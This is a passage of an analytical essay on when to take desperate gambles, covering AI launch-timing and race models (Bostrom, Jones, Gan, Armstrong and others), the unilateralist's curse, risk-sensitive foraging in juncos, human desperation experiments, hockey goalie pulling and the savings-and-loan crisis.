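In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström says he was shocked that Bostrom wrote the paper, since Bostrom's earlier work had argued that future generations matter enormously. Häggström says most people would not accept a high chance of extinction in exchange for a thousand-year life. He objects that the paper mostly measures people's welfare rather than their preferences, and that it does not address consent. He calls its stated limits a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown recommendations other people will take from it.

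In discussions of the paper, Bostrom replied that concern for existing people is only part of a plausible moral view, but that it can be useful to study one part at a time. He also pointed out that voters and governments spend far more on people alive now than on people who might live in the distant future. His critics answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist. Existing people can want humanity to continue, so leaving out future generations also leaves out something existing people care about.

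Another reader based a sharper objection on one of the paper's footnotes, according to which the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. The 97% break-even would then justify a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years, since 3% of 1,400 is 42 years, slightly more than 40. Most people would find this plan monstrous. Yet a 97% chance of killing everyone seems even worse to anyone who cares about the future, because the plan leaves survivors who could rebuild.

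Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when launching raises life expectancy, not when it is acceptable, and that later versions include some of what it omits. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing a technology to go ahead. These replies fairly answer anyone who quotes 97% as his recommendation, but the reader's objection also applies to the later versions. In the version where launch happens at a 21% risk, the corresponding plan would kill about a fifth of humanity to extend everyone else's lives.

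Even modest concern for future generations can justify a much longer wait. Suppose the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. In the basic model, people maximize their life expectancy by waiting about 9 years and launching at a risk of 32%. If, as another reader suggested, they would give up 10% of that life expectancy for the sake of later generations, they could wait nearly 22 years and launch at a risk of 16%.

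The analysis also treats death as the worst outcome, though a misaligned or misused superintelligence could keep people alive in permanent servitude. It gives no probability that medicine will slow ageing without superintelligence, even though Bostrom shows that such progress could lengthen the best pause. In one scenario, where the first system exists now and its launch risk is 80%, the best pause rises from 6 years to 18 if ordinary death rates fall as low as superintelligence would have made them.

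### Growth against extinction

Economists have asked how much extinction risk people should accept for higher incomes. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) studies a planner who chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. In the simplest case, as Stanford's business school describes it, the AI has a 1% chance of ending the world each year, or about a one-in-three chance over 40 years. Under some common assumptions about how people value money, they should accept that risk in return for a 50-fold increase in consumption, which means growth of about 10% a year.

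The one-in-three result depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones assumes logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of consumption adds the same benefit, so a 50-fold increase adds the benefit of between five and six doublings. If people are more averse to risk, with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, each doubling adds half as much benefit as the one before. No increase in consumption can then be worth more than twice the first doubling, so the planner should be very cautious.

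Small changes in the risk also matter. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that if the yearly risk doubles, even someone with logarithmic utility should never run the AI. But the acceptable risk rises a great deal if the AI also reduces deaths from other causes, because an extra year of life, unlike an extra dollar, keeps much of its value for people who are already rich.

Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model by adding the option of pausing to do safety work. According to an August 2025 correction, the code had sometimes settled on a pause that was better than similar ones but not the best overall. With the corrected code, pausing was worthwhile in some cases.

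Discounting the future can favour either delay or haste, depending on whether a model counts future generations. In Bostrom's basic model it favours delay, because it reduces the value of the main distant benefit, the very long life that a launch might bring. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a planner who also counts the distant future of humanity. Without discounting, a future in which humans never go extinct has infinite value, so no finite gain from faster growth can make up for losing it. With discounting, faster growth now can be worth more than survival later, even if eventual extinction is certain.

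### Danger during the wait, and progress that nobody has measured

In the basic models, the background risk comes from wars, pandemics and ordinary illness, not from AI. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) studies a case in which much of it comes from existing AI systems. In this case, a company takes 18 months to go from AI that can automate all software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. At full speed, it has a 75% chance of losing control irreversibly. Running each system is dangerous, and so is training a stronger one. A pause stops the danger from training but not the danger from running the systems the company already has.

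Gan's condition for a useful pause is similar to Binder's. Pausing for another month is worthwhile if the safety knowledge gained would remove more of the danger still ahead than the current system creates in that month. At the start of the scenario, a month of safety research removes about 50 times as much danger as the pause adds. After about 16 months, the current system is so dangerous, and so little of the danger is still ahead, that pausing adds more danger than it removes.

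Pausing for a year at the start and moving the computing power for capability research to safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. This seems to contradict the advice to hurry first and pause at the end. Gan finds that a later pause is clearly better only when more advanced systems make safety research more productive and early knowledge loses value as AI changes. If safety research becomes three times as productive and half of the early knowledge is lost, it is best to start the pause after nine months, but the risk is still 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

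Much of the disagreement comes from what each model assumes about the final system. In the example that favoured hurrying, Bostrom assumes that safety progress, measured by the logarithm of the launch risk, becomes more than 20 times as fast once the system exists. His main version also assumes that a finished but undeployed system adds no danger while researchers study it. If its developers cannot contain it, the late pause happens when waiting is most dangerous.

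Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. The scenario's figures come from forecasters' judgments. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as those judgments imply, no policy can keep the monthly risk below about 5% without delaying some stage of development by more than a year. If safety research produces nothing, pausing only increases the danger.

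These models show that refusing to launch does harm, and that the harm is large for people who are old or ill. They also imply that someone who thinks caution has failed would need evidence that safety progress has become too slow to justify the danger of waiting another year. A high launch risk is not enough to justify launching now, because the risk may still be falling fast enough to make waiting worthwhile.

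## Models with several actors: races, lone gamblers and risks imposed on others

The timing models mostly assume that a single planner decides. In reality, several companies and governments will make these decisions, each partly for its own benefit, and a gamble that improves one actor's prospects can worsen everyone else's.

### The one behind gambles

Economists who study research races find the same pattern as in sport. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, gives conditions under which the leader of a long race chooses a safe technology and the laggard a risky one. Anderson and Cabral (2004), in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, find that patient players do the same once one is far enough ahead. In that model, the risky option has the same average result as the safe one.

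A laggard may also accept a worse average result. In *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, Cabral (2000) imagines two laboratories trying to improve a superconductor, each choosing between two materials. If both choose the same material, it works for both or for neither, and the gap between them doesn't change. The laggard can therefore catch up only by choosing the other material, even if it is less likely to work.

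Suppose the leader's material has a 50% chance of working and the other material has a 48% chance. A laggard who switches to the other material gains a step on the leader 24% of the time and loses one 26% of the time. These odds are slightly unfavourable, but copying the leader would guarantee staying behind. The leader would rather copy the laggard, as the leading boat does in a two-boat sailing race. Since neither knows what the other will pick, both choose partly at random. The leader picks the better material more often, so its lead tends to grow.

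This holds only when the materials are almost equally promising. If one is much better, both laboratories choose it. Cabral suspects that the best strategy is much more complicated with more than two competitors.

The laggard's gamble does no wider harm here, and society might benefit from having both materials tested. But if the laggard tries to catch up by skipping safety work, a failure can hurt everyone.

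### Races with a shared disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race. Each team is assigned a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

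When the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but it may have to cut safety to do so. Suppose it leads by Δ and chooses safety level s. The second team could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would give it an expected value of about s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore stays behind only if

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e

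With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60%. With a lead of 0.1 and the same enmity, the risk is 80%. Adding teams tends to narrow the lead. With an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

In later models, close races are not always the most dangerous. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a state far behind its rival, or only moderately hostile to it, has little reason to cut corners on safety, so the danger rises if it catches up. A capable laggard that hates its rival will cut corners, so the danger falls if it catches up. They also find that making a technology safer can increase total risk, because states may respond by deploying more dangerous versions of it.

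Information about rivals can also raise or lower the risk. Armstrong and his co-authors found that danger was lowest when no team knew anyone's capability, including its own. In *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) conclude that states compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. In their model, making capabilities public is safer on balance than leaving each state to know only its own.

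There is little experimental evidence on these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race in pairs. In each round, a player moved 1 step by choosing safe development or 1.5 steps by choosing unsafe development. Choosing unsafe development also raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. The researchers had preregistered hypotheses that the maximum risk and players' general attitude to risk affected how often they chose unsafe development. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and neither did players' attitude to risk.

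In a later, exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. They also seemed to choose it more when they were behind, but that result was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. A setback in this game hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment can't show how people behave when a disaster would also hurt others.

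### Does a bigger disaster stop the race?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the threat of a shared disaster, however terrible, won't make everyone careful. Suppose two rivals can each launch a powerful AI that has an 80% chance of working. The first to launch spends 10 and wins a prize of 100 if the AI works. If it fails, both rivals lose 1,000. Launching first is then worth 80 − 200 − 10 = −130, while watching the rival launch is worth −200. Each would rather launch than watch the other do it, although both would be better off if neither launched. If the disaster were ten times as bad, launching first would still be better by 70, because both rivals suffer the disaster whoever causes it.

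The incentive is stronger for an actor who thinks it is safer than its rival. If it puts its own chance of success at 85% and its rival's at 80%, the advantage of going first rises from 70 to 125. If the disaster is ten times as bad, the advantage rises to 575, so the actors most afraid of a catastrophe can have the most reason to hurry. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium". Two rivals can both have it if each believes it is the safer one, though at least one of them must be wrong.

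Tan's result depends on the assumption that the rival will launch anyway. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up or pause at any time and respond to each other. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that research. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer stable, and the leader pauses at some point until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible, and which one occurs depends largely on what each firm expects of the other. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

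Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also find that a mutual pause can be in two states' interest if both fear losing control of AI enough. But when one state is well ahead and the feared harm is moderate, the leader may pause while the laggard gambles on overtaking it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who find falling behind unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

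Arguments for racing depend on the premise that "they will do it anyway", which needs evidence. Holding back may achieve little if the premise is true, but launching creates most of the danger if a rival would also have held back.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses illustrative numbers to show the effect of competition. The paper adds rivals to the scenario from the work on pauses, in which development takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If three companies instead followed a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, development would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%. Each racing company ignores the two thirds of the danger from its own speed that falls on the other two, and it also hopes to win a commercial prize.

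In this scenario the prize matters much more than the ignored danger, but Gan set the prize's strength to make the companies race at the assumed speed. The more useful result may be that one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all three, because its rivals slow down only partly. AI company employees who petitioned for an international slowdown made a similar point, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

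Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when the number of competing firms exceeds a critical level, all of them race to build artificial general intelligence, even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them.

Most of these models assume a large reward for finishing first. A critique in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argues that AI competition has no finish line and that knowledge leaks so quickly that racing ahead often speeds up one's rivals. If that is right, the laggard has less to gain from a desperate gamble than those models imply.

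### The most optimistic actor decides

Too many actors may gamble even when none of them cares about winning. Suppose ten actors can each take a harmful step, and each has a 10% chance of misjudging it as good. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gave this problem its name. If N actors each have a probability p of misjudging the step, the chance that somebody takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, who released a few European rabbits in Australia in 1859 to hunt. Many other people could have done the same, and only one of them had to do it to start a plague.

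The curse is weaker when actors make the same mistakes. If all ten rely on one analysis with a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that anyone acts is only 10%. But an actor who judges independently and finds that everyone else has declined to act should suspect that its own estimate is too high.

Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that the actors share their information, demand stronger evidence before acting alone, or leave the decision to a vote, an institution or one chosen person. To illustrate the stronger evidence threshold, suppose four actors estimate a step's value with independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The true value is −0.5 for a harmful step and +0.5 for a good one.

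| Rule | Chance that someone takes the harmful step | Chance that someone takes the good step |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts if its own estimate is above 0 | 77% | 99% |
| Each acts only if its own estimate is above 1 | 24% | 77% |
| One chosen actor decides | 31% | 69% |
| All four average their estimates | 16% | 84% |

Every remedy prevents some good steps. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a threshold of 1 is best for four actors, under their assumptions about how good such steps usually are. This threshold blocks the harmful step much more often, but it also blocks the good one 23% of the time. Averaging blocks the harmful step more often still and the good one less often, but it requires the actors to find one another and share what they know. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until a conference the following year could settle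 safety guidelines.

The best-known example in favour of acting alone is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history may not show a net benefit from conformity, a concession that the forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises. Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone helped them. Neither explanation shows that acting alone is usually harmful. The case for restraint is strongest when a mistake would be irreversible, as it would be with superintelligence.

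Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem. If a good treaty needs ten states to agree and each has a 10% chance of misjudging it as harmful, it fails 65% of the time. A worldwide halt to AI development could fail this way if even one capable state underestimated the danger.

### Many gambles that are each fairly safe

Ten independent gambles that are each 90% safe have only a 35% chance of all succeeding. The arithmetic is the same as in the unilateralist's curse, but here each actor may have judged its own risk correctly, so pooling their estimates would not help. They would need to limit the number of gambles.

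A bet that is worth taking once can become a bad one when others copy it, so the case for a desperate bet depends on how many others will make one. Suppose humanity has a 5% chance of survival under the cautious strategy, and one company has a plan with a 30% chance of saving humanity and a 70% chance of killing everyone. If only that company acts, the plan is a large improvement. If a second company independently tries an equally risky plan at the same time, and either failure would be fatal, humanity's chance of survival falls to 9%. With three companies it is 2.7%, which is worse than caution.

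A popular rule among start-up founders is that a company should take high-variance gambles if it is "default-dead", meaning that on its current course it will run out of money before it breaks even. In a favourite story, the founder of FedEx took the company's last $5,000 to Las Vegas, won $27,000 at blackjack and paid a $24,000 fuel bill. People who discuss AI strategy have asked whether humanity is default-dead too.

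The founder could lose only the company. Its investors had accepted that risk, and other delivery firms would have survived its failure. If ten start-ups each have an independent 10% chance of a breakthrough, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, and customers benefit even if the other nine fail. By the same calculation, ten AI projects that each have a 10% chance of causing human extinction create a 65% chance that at least one does, and the successes of the others would then be worth nothing.

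It also matters who is default-dead. An AI company that is falling behind may be default-dead as a competitor while humanity's prospects are still good. A gamble could then make sense for its shareholders but be terrible for everyone else, as when a failing bank gambles with insured deposits because others will cover the loss.

### Whose agreement a gamble needs

Tan proposes making developers liable for the damage they risk, which would give them a reason to wait. No court could collect damages after an extinction, so liability would have to deter developers beforehand. Even a developer who could pay would still be making the choice for people who had not agreed to it.

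Letting the possible gamblers vote among themselves would not solve this. Bostrom and his co-authors describe a case in which three actors could take a step that would affect millions of people. Two of the three favour it, but nearly all of the people affected think it harmful. A vote among the three would also exclude anyone who never built the capability because they thought the step was a bad idea, just as a vote among the leading AI developers would exclude those who refused to join the race. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. A poll of one country doesn't measure world opinion, but it is evidence against assuming that the public has consented.

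Defenders of a gamble can reply that holding back also imposes a risk. If caution leaves humanity a 5% chance and the gamble offers 30%, refusing the gamble is also a choice made for billions of people. This is a serious reply, but it depends on the estimates being right, and the people at risk may have good reasons to reject them. A doctor may treat an unconscious patient without consent because the patient can't answer, but the public can be asked whether it accepts the gamble.

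In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish argues against violence and sabotage, which someone who thinks humanity is nearly certain to lose might think worth trying. Ladish grants for the sake of argument that the odds are terrible, but says most violent plans are "really dumb and unlikely to work." Commenters on the essay added that a violent plan can look sensible only because its author has assumed that nobody else will find a better one. They also argued that extreme acts can destroy the trust any coordinated solution would need, and that doing great damage is much easier than solving the problem.

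Those objections concern effectiveness, so they might not persuade someone who is sure their own plan would work. That person still has reason to doubt the plan because of the unilateralist's curse. Among many frightened people, the one who acts is likely to be the one who most overestimates the plan. Laws help by taking such decisions away from whoever is most confident. There is also an ethical objection that doesn't depend on the odds. Violence deliberately harms people who have not agreed to it, and believing that humanity is in danger gives nobody the authority to harm them.

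## How animals, people and organisations behave when the safe option is not enough

Models of gambling from behind assume that actors take more risk when the safe option falls short. Biologists have tested this assumption since 1980, mostly on small animals that can starve overnight. *Recent advances in our understanding of risk-sensitive foraging preferences* (Bateson, 2002) gives the example of a bird choosing what to eat before a long, cold night. One food source always provides three seeds, and the other provides either six or none, with equal probability. If three seeds are enough to last until morning, the bird should take them. If it needs more than three, it will certainly die if it chooses the safe source but has a 50% chance of surviving if it chooses the variable one.

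The biologist David Stephens derived the *energy-budget rule* in 1981 from the same bell-curve formula that makes long shots the better choice for a team far behind. Under this rule, an animal should prefer constant food if its expected intake covers its needs (a positive energy budget) and variable food with the same average if its expected intake falls short (a negative budget).

### Hungry juncos

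Thomas Caraco and two colleagues published the first test in 1980, using seven yellow-eyed juncos, a small North American bird. The five birds tested on a positive budget preferred a perch with a fixed number of seeds, while the four tested on a negative budget preferred one where the number varied. Two birds were tested on both budgets, and both switched preference.

*Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)* (Caraco, 1981) reported a larger test with four birds of a related species. A junco in the aviary ate about 765 millet seeds a day to keep its weight steady. It ate 163 of these in the first 90 minutes, so it needed another 602 by dusk. Caraco withheld food for one to four hours, then fed the bird at a fixed average rate. In each experiment, the bird had 24 trials to learn what two dishes offered, then 25 free choices. Choosing the same dish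 at least 18 times counted as a preference.

| Energy budget | Hours without food | Average seeds per hour afterwards | Expected seeds by dusk (602 needed) | Experiments preferring constant food | Preferring variable food | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1 | 120 | 900 | 26 | 2 | 6 |
| Balanced | 2 | 90 | 585 | 11 | 3 | 16 |
| Negative | 4 | 60 | 270 | 0 | 19 | 1 |

The shift is very clear, but these 84 experiments involved only four birds, just two of which went through all three budgets. A later experiment kept the food the same and changed the temperature. Yellow-eyed juncos chose between a dish that always gave three seeds and one that gave either six or none. At 19°C, where three seeds per trial were enough, they preferred the constant dish, and at 1°C, where three were too few, they preferred the variable one. Bateson considers this the clearest demonstration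 of the effect.

One detail of the 1981 experiment casts doubt on the idea that the birds were calculating their chances. The variable dish never gave more than twice its average, so even a bird on the short ration that won every gamble would have had only 540 seeds by dusk, fewer than the 602 it needed to keep its weight steady. A bird might survive a night on less than that, so gambling may still have helped. But the birds may also have been following a habit that usually works in the wild, whether or not it could work in the aviary.

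### Why later studies found less

The rule has done much worse in later tests. *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* (Houston and Rosenström, 2023) cites a count by Alex Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden, who found the predicted switch in only 10 of 35 studies. Failures also became more common over time, even though journals tend to favour positive results. Some animals do the opposite of what the rule predicts. In *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*, mice with free access to food and water had no preference between a safe and a risky option, but mice deprived of either became more cautious.

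Part of the explanation may be that an animal can be hungry but still able to survive on the safe option. A large animal can miss a day's food and make it up later, and studies that contradicted the rule have tended to use larger species. Houston and Rosenström criticise writers who apply the rule to anyone who is badly off or far from something they want. The case for gambling depends on there being a threshold that the safe option can't reach.

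Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, defend a gradual version of the rule. They compare an animal's chance of survival on a constant food source with its chance on a variable one that has the same average. If the average is 0.3 standard deviations below what the animal needs, gambling on the variable source raises its chance of survival from zero to 38%. If the average is 1.5 standard deviations too low, the chance rises only to 7%, and at three standard deviations it rises to about 0.1%. Likewise, well-fed animals with plenty to spare lose very little by gambling. Natural selection should therefore produce strong preferences only when the average is close to what the animal needs.

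This could explain many of the studies that found no preference, but it makes the rule harder to disprove, because any preference far from the threshold would be compatible with it. The explanation also fits Caraco's juncos poorly, because they gambled most consistently when they were far below the threshold.

The energy-budget rule also implies that an animal that gambles and loses should gamble again, because it is now even further behind. Houston and Rosenström point out that monkeys and people often do the reverse, repeating a gamble after a win and abandoning it after a loss, which is a sensible way to learn which option is better.

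Animals also have options that the simple experiment leaves out. A reviewer of Caraco's paper suggested that an animal in a chronically poor environment might do better to reduce its energy needs and keep avoiding risk. Rufous hummingbirds reduce theirs at night by going into torpor, a state of slowed metabolism. In some experiments, they also seem to prefer a moderate level of risk. Houston and Rosenström explain that this can be the best choice for an animal with one threshold for survival and a higher one for reproduction. A moderate gamble may give it a chance to breed without endangering its survival, while a larger gamble risks both.

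Background risk can also justify gambling when an animal has enough food, if it could achieve something worthwhile, such as breeding, before it is killed. When it may be eaten tomorrow whatever it does today, waiting to build up the reserves it needs to breed is less attractive. But in models where an animal can influence only its risk of starvation, adding the same risk of predation to every option doesn't change which is best.

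### Animals that stay too long

Info-gap theory makes a prediction about a different decision, which is when an animal should leave one feeding area, or *patch*, for another. According to the *marginal value theorem*, a standard result in biology, an animal that wants as much food as possible should leave when it expects to gain more elsewhere, after subtracting the energy used to travel.

In *Info-Gap Robust-Satisficing Model of Foraging Behavior*, Carmel and Ben-Haim (2005) assume instead that the animal needs a minimum amount of energy. They measure robustness as the largest percentage error in the estimated feeding rates that would still leave the animal with enough. Suppose an animal has 100 minutes left to feed. It gains 4 units of energy a minute where it is and expects 5 a minute elsewhere, but the journey uses 20 units. Moving should yield 480 units and staying 400, so under the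 marginal value theorem the animal should move.

If the animal needs 200 units, moving is also the more robust choice, because the animal would still get enough if the feeding rate were 56% lower than expected, compared with 50% for staying. If it needs only 50 units, staying is slightly more robust, at 87.5% against 86%. Staying is more robust below a requirement of 80 units, and moving is more robust above it. The travel cost is certain but the better food is not, so an animal that needs little should be more willing to stay.

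Carmel and Ben-Haim compared the two theories with 26 studies of animals ranging from bumblebees to armadillos. In 19 studies, the animals stayed significantly longer than the marginal value theorem predicted. Four studies matched the theorem, and three fitted neither theory.

This is weaker support for satisficing than it looks. Biologists already knew that animals stay too long, and had proposed other explanations. To test their own explanation, Carmel and Ben-Haim would have needed to know how much energy each animal required, which they say was not feasible. Instead, they inferred that the requirements were low, because many of the animals were well fed, the laboratory conditions were mild, and nobody reported any deaths. The predicted advantage of staying can also be tiny, as in the example.

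Even if they are right, their evidence is about animals whose current patch is good enough, so it can't show that animals gamble when the patch isn't good enough. Ben-Haim has since cited foraging as evidence that robust strategies are good bets, on the grounds that competition eliminates animals that bet badly. That argument depends on many generations of animals facing similar choices, so it has little bearing on a first attempt to build superintelligence.

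### People with a target to meet

In experiments with human volunteers, researchers can set the requirement and vary it. Mishra and Lalumière (2010), in *You can't always get what you want*, tested whether people take more risk when safer options are unlikely to meet their needs. *Desperation and inequality increase stealing* summarises tasks in which participants failed unless they reached a minimum yield. They shifted to riskier options as the safe one became less likely to reach that minimum.

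Other experiments have found the same pattern. According to *Keep your budget together! Investigating determinants on risky decision-making about losses*, Mishra and colleagues asked people to choose between imaginary investments to pay off an imaginary debt, and people took more risk when the safer investments could not pay it off. Adele Diederich and colleagues had participants play several rounds of a game with a points target, and participants chose the risky option more often when the target was high.

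People often choose differently when the same options are described as gains rather than losses. A pressing need increased this difference in Mishra's experiment and reduced it in Diederich's.

These experiments are good evidence that a higher requirement causes people to take more risk, because the researchers controlled the requirement. But the participants knew exactly what they needed, and usually how likely each option was to provide it. They were typically students or people recruited online, and the worst that could happen was missing out on a payment.

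De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025), in *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, looked for the same behaviour outside the laboratory. They theorise that people try to stay above a *desperation threshold*, the amount needed for basic necessities. People just above it should avoid risk because a loss could push them below, and people already below it should take risks. For someone €600 short of the rent, for example, a guaranteed €500 isn't enough, but a 50% chance of €800 would cover the rent half the time.

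The researchers surveyed 472 adults in France and the UK once a month for up to a year. Each survey asked people to choose between a 50% chance of €800 and a guaranteed amount, which rose from €100 to €700 over seven questions. Someone who chose the gamble more than four times turned down a guaranteed amount larger than the gamble's average payout of €400.

| Group of survey responses | Chose the gamble more than four times | Never chose the gamble |
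|---|---|---|
| All responses | 6% | 17.4% |
| Lowest 5% by income relative to unavoidable costs | 8.4% | 34.7% |
| Lowest 5% by people's own sense of financial security | 12% | 23.7% |

Extreme gambling was twice as common among people who felt least secure, but refusing every gamble was also more common. In this group, people who refused every gamble outnumbered the extreme gamblers by about two to one. The increase in gambling was not statistically significant when the researchers measured poverty by income and costs.

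The evidence for a threshold was also mixed. When de Courson and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the data, they found the predicted V-shape for people's sense of security: risk-taking fell as security declined, then rose steeply among the least secure 4% of responses. The V-shape did not appear when they fitted a smooth curve, and it was not clear in the income measure. The gambles were hypothetical, and the survey can't establish that poverty caused the risk-taking, because someone who is panicking for another reason might both feel poorer and be more willing to gamble.

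Most of these experiments leave out harm to others. In *Desperation and inequality increase stealing*, the risky option was to take resources from another participant, with some chance of being caught and punished. Desperation made people steal more, which suggests that need can lead people to impose losses on others as well as accept risks for themselves.

### Trailing in sport

Sports teams face real stakes and know exactly how far behind they are. An ice-hockey team that is losing near the end of a game can gamble by replacing its goalkeeper with an extra attacker, which makes it more likely to score but leaves its net empty.

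*Pulling the Goalie* (2018), by the investment managers Clifford Asness and Aaron Brown, estimates how removing a goalkeeper affects scoring in North America's National Hockey League. With both goalkeepers on the ice, each team has about a 0.65% chance of scoring in any ten seconds. A team without its goalkeeper has about a 2% chance of scoring and a 4.3% chance of conceding, so a losing team that removes its goalkeeper falls further behind on average. That matters little near the end of a game, because losing by two goals is no worse in the league table than losing by one.

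Asness and Brown calculated that a team one goal behind should remove its goalkeeper with a little over six minutes left, and a team two goals behind with about 13 minutes left. Coaches traditionally waited until roughly the last minute. They now do it earlier, but usually still much later than Asness and Brown recommend.

At those scoring rates, a team one goal behind with just over six minutes left can expect about 0.43 league points if it removes the goalkeeper immediately and 0.33 if it waits until the last minute. A win is worth two points, so a team that waits loses about a twentieth of a win on average each time. The estimate assumes that opponents would not get better at scoring into an empty net with more practice.

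Coaches probably delay pulling the goaltender partly because an early goal into the empty net looks like their fault, while a one-goal defeat looks like bad luck. Leaders of other organisations may avoid useful gambles for the same reason. But hockey coaches can draw on scoring rates from thousands of games, and their teams can play again after a loss. Someone betting on an untested AI safety plan has no such record and may not get another attempt.

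Weightlifters announce each weight in advance, so researchers can separate the risk they take from how well they perform. In a 2012 study of international competitions, the economists Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero found that lifters just behind the leaders took the most risk. Those far down the rankings took less, which resembles the gradual version of the energy-budget rule, since someone too far behind gains little from a gamble. Lifters near the top also performed worse than expected, even though they had the most to gain from a successful lift.

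Basketball teams may take too much risk when they are behind, the opposite of the hockey coaches' mistake. A study of the National Basketball Association by Christian Grund and colleagues found that trailing teams attempted more three-point shots, but that this rarely helped them. The comparison doesn't show exactly how much the extra risk hurt them, because teams that fall behind are often already weaker and their opponents can anticipate the long shots. Skinner's calculation suggests one reason why this might fail, since a team only slightly behind should still take the shots that score more points on average.

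### Banks with nothing left to lose

American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, used short-term deposits to make long-term home loans, mostly at fixed interest rates. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, many thrifts had to pay depositors more than their old loans earned, and hundreds became insolvent. The federal government insured deposits up to $100,000, so most depositors had no reason to withdraw their money.

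An insolvent thrift could then gain by making risky loans, a strategy economists call *gambling for resurrection*. Suppose a thrift owes depositors $100 million but has assets worth $90 million. If it closes, its owners get nothing and the insurer pays $10 million. Suppose it instead puts everything into a property scheme with a 30% chance of being worth $120 million and a 70% chance of being worth $50 million.

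| | Thrift closes | Thrift gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of assets | $90 million | $71 million |
| Average gain to owners | $0 | $6 million |
| Average cost to insurer | $10 million | $35 million |

The gamble destroys $19 million on average, but it is the owners' only chance of ending up with anything.

Regulators gave many insolvent thrifts the chance to make such bets. In 1983, closing the insolvent thrifts would have cost an estimated $25 billion, but their insurance fund had only about $6 billion. Regulators therefore let many stay open, while Congress and some states gave thrifts more freedom to invest outside home loans. The industry's assets grew by 56% between the end of 1982 and the end of 1985, more than twice as fast as commercial banks' assets, and much of the new lending was for risky commercial property.

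According to a 2000 study by Timothy Curry and Lynn Shibut of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, 1,043 thrifts with more than $500 billion in assets failed between 1986 and 1995. The cleanup cost about $153 billion, roughly six times the 1983 estimate before adjusting for inflation. Taxpayers paid about $124 billion of that.

Gambling did not cause all of this increase. Some owners committed fraud, property values fell in Texas and elsewhere, and a 1986 change in tax law made commercial property less attractive. The totals show how expensive it can be to leave failing institutions in charge of other people's money, but they don't show how many insolvent thrifts gambled, or how many of those survived by luck.

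Congress responded in 1991 with a law requiring regulators to intervene as a bank's capital falls through a series of fixed levels. At first, the bank must limit its growth and produce a plan to rebuild its capital. If its capital keeps falling, regulators must normally take it over or close it, ideally before its owners have nothing left to lose.

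## Flood and climate plans that say in advance when to abandon small measures

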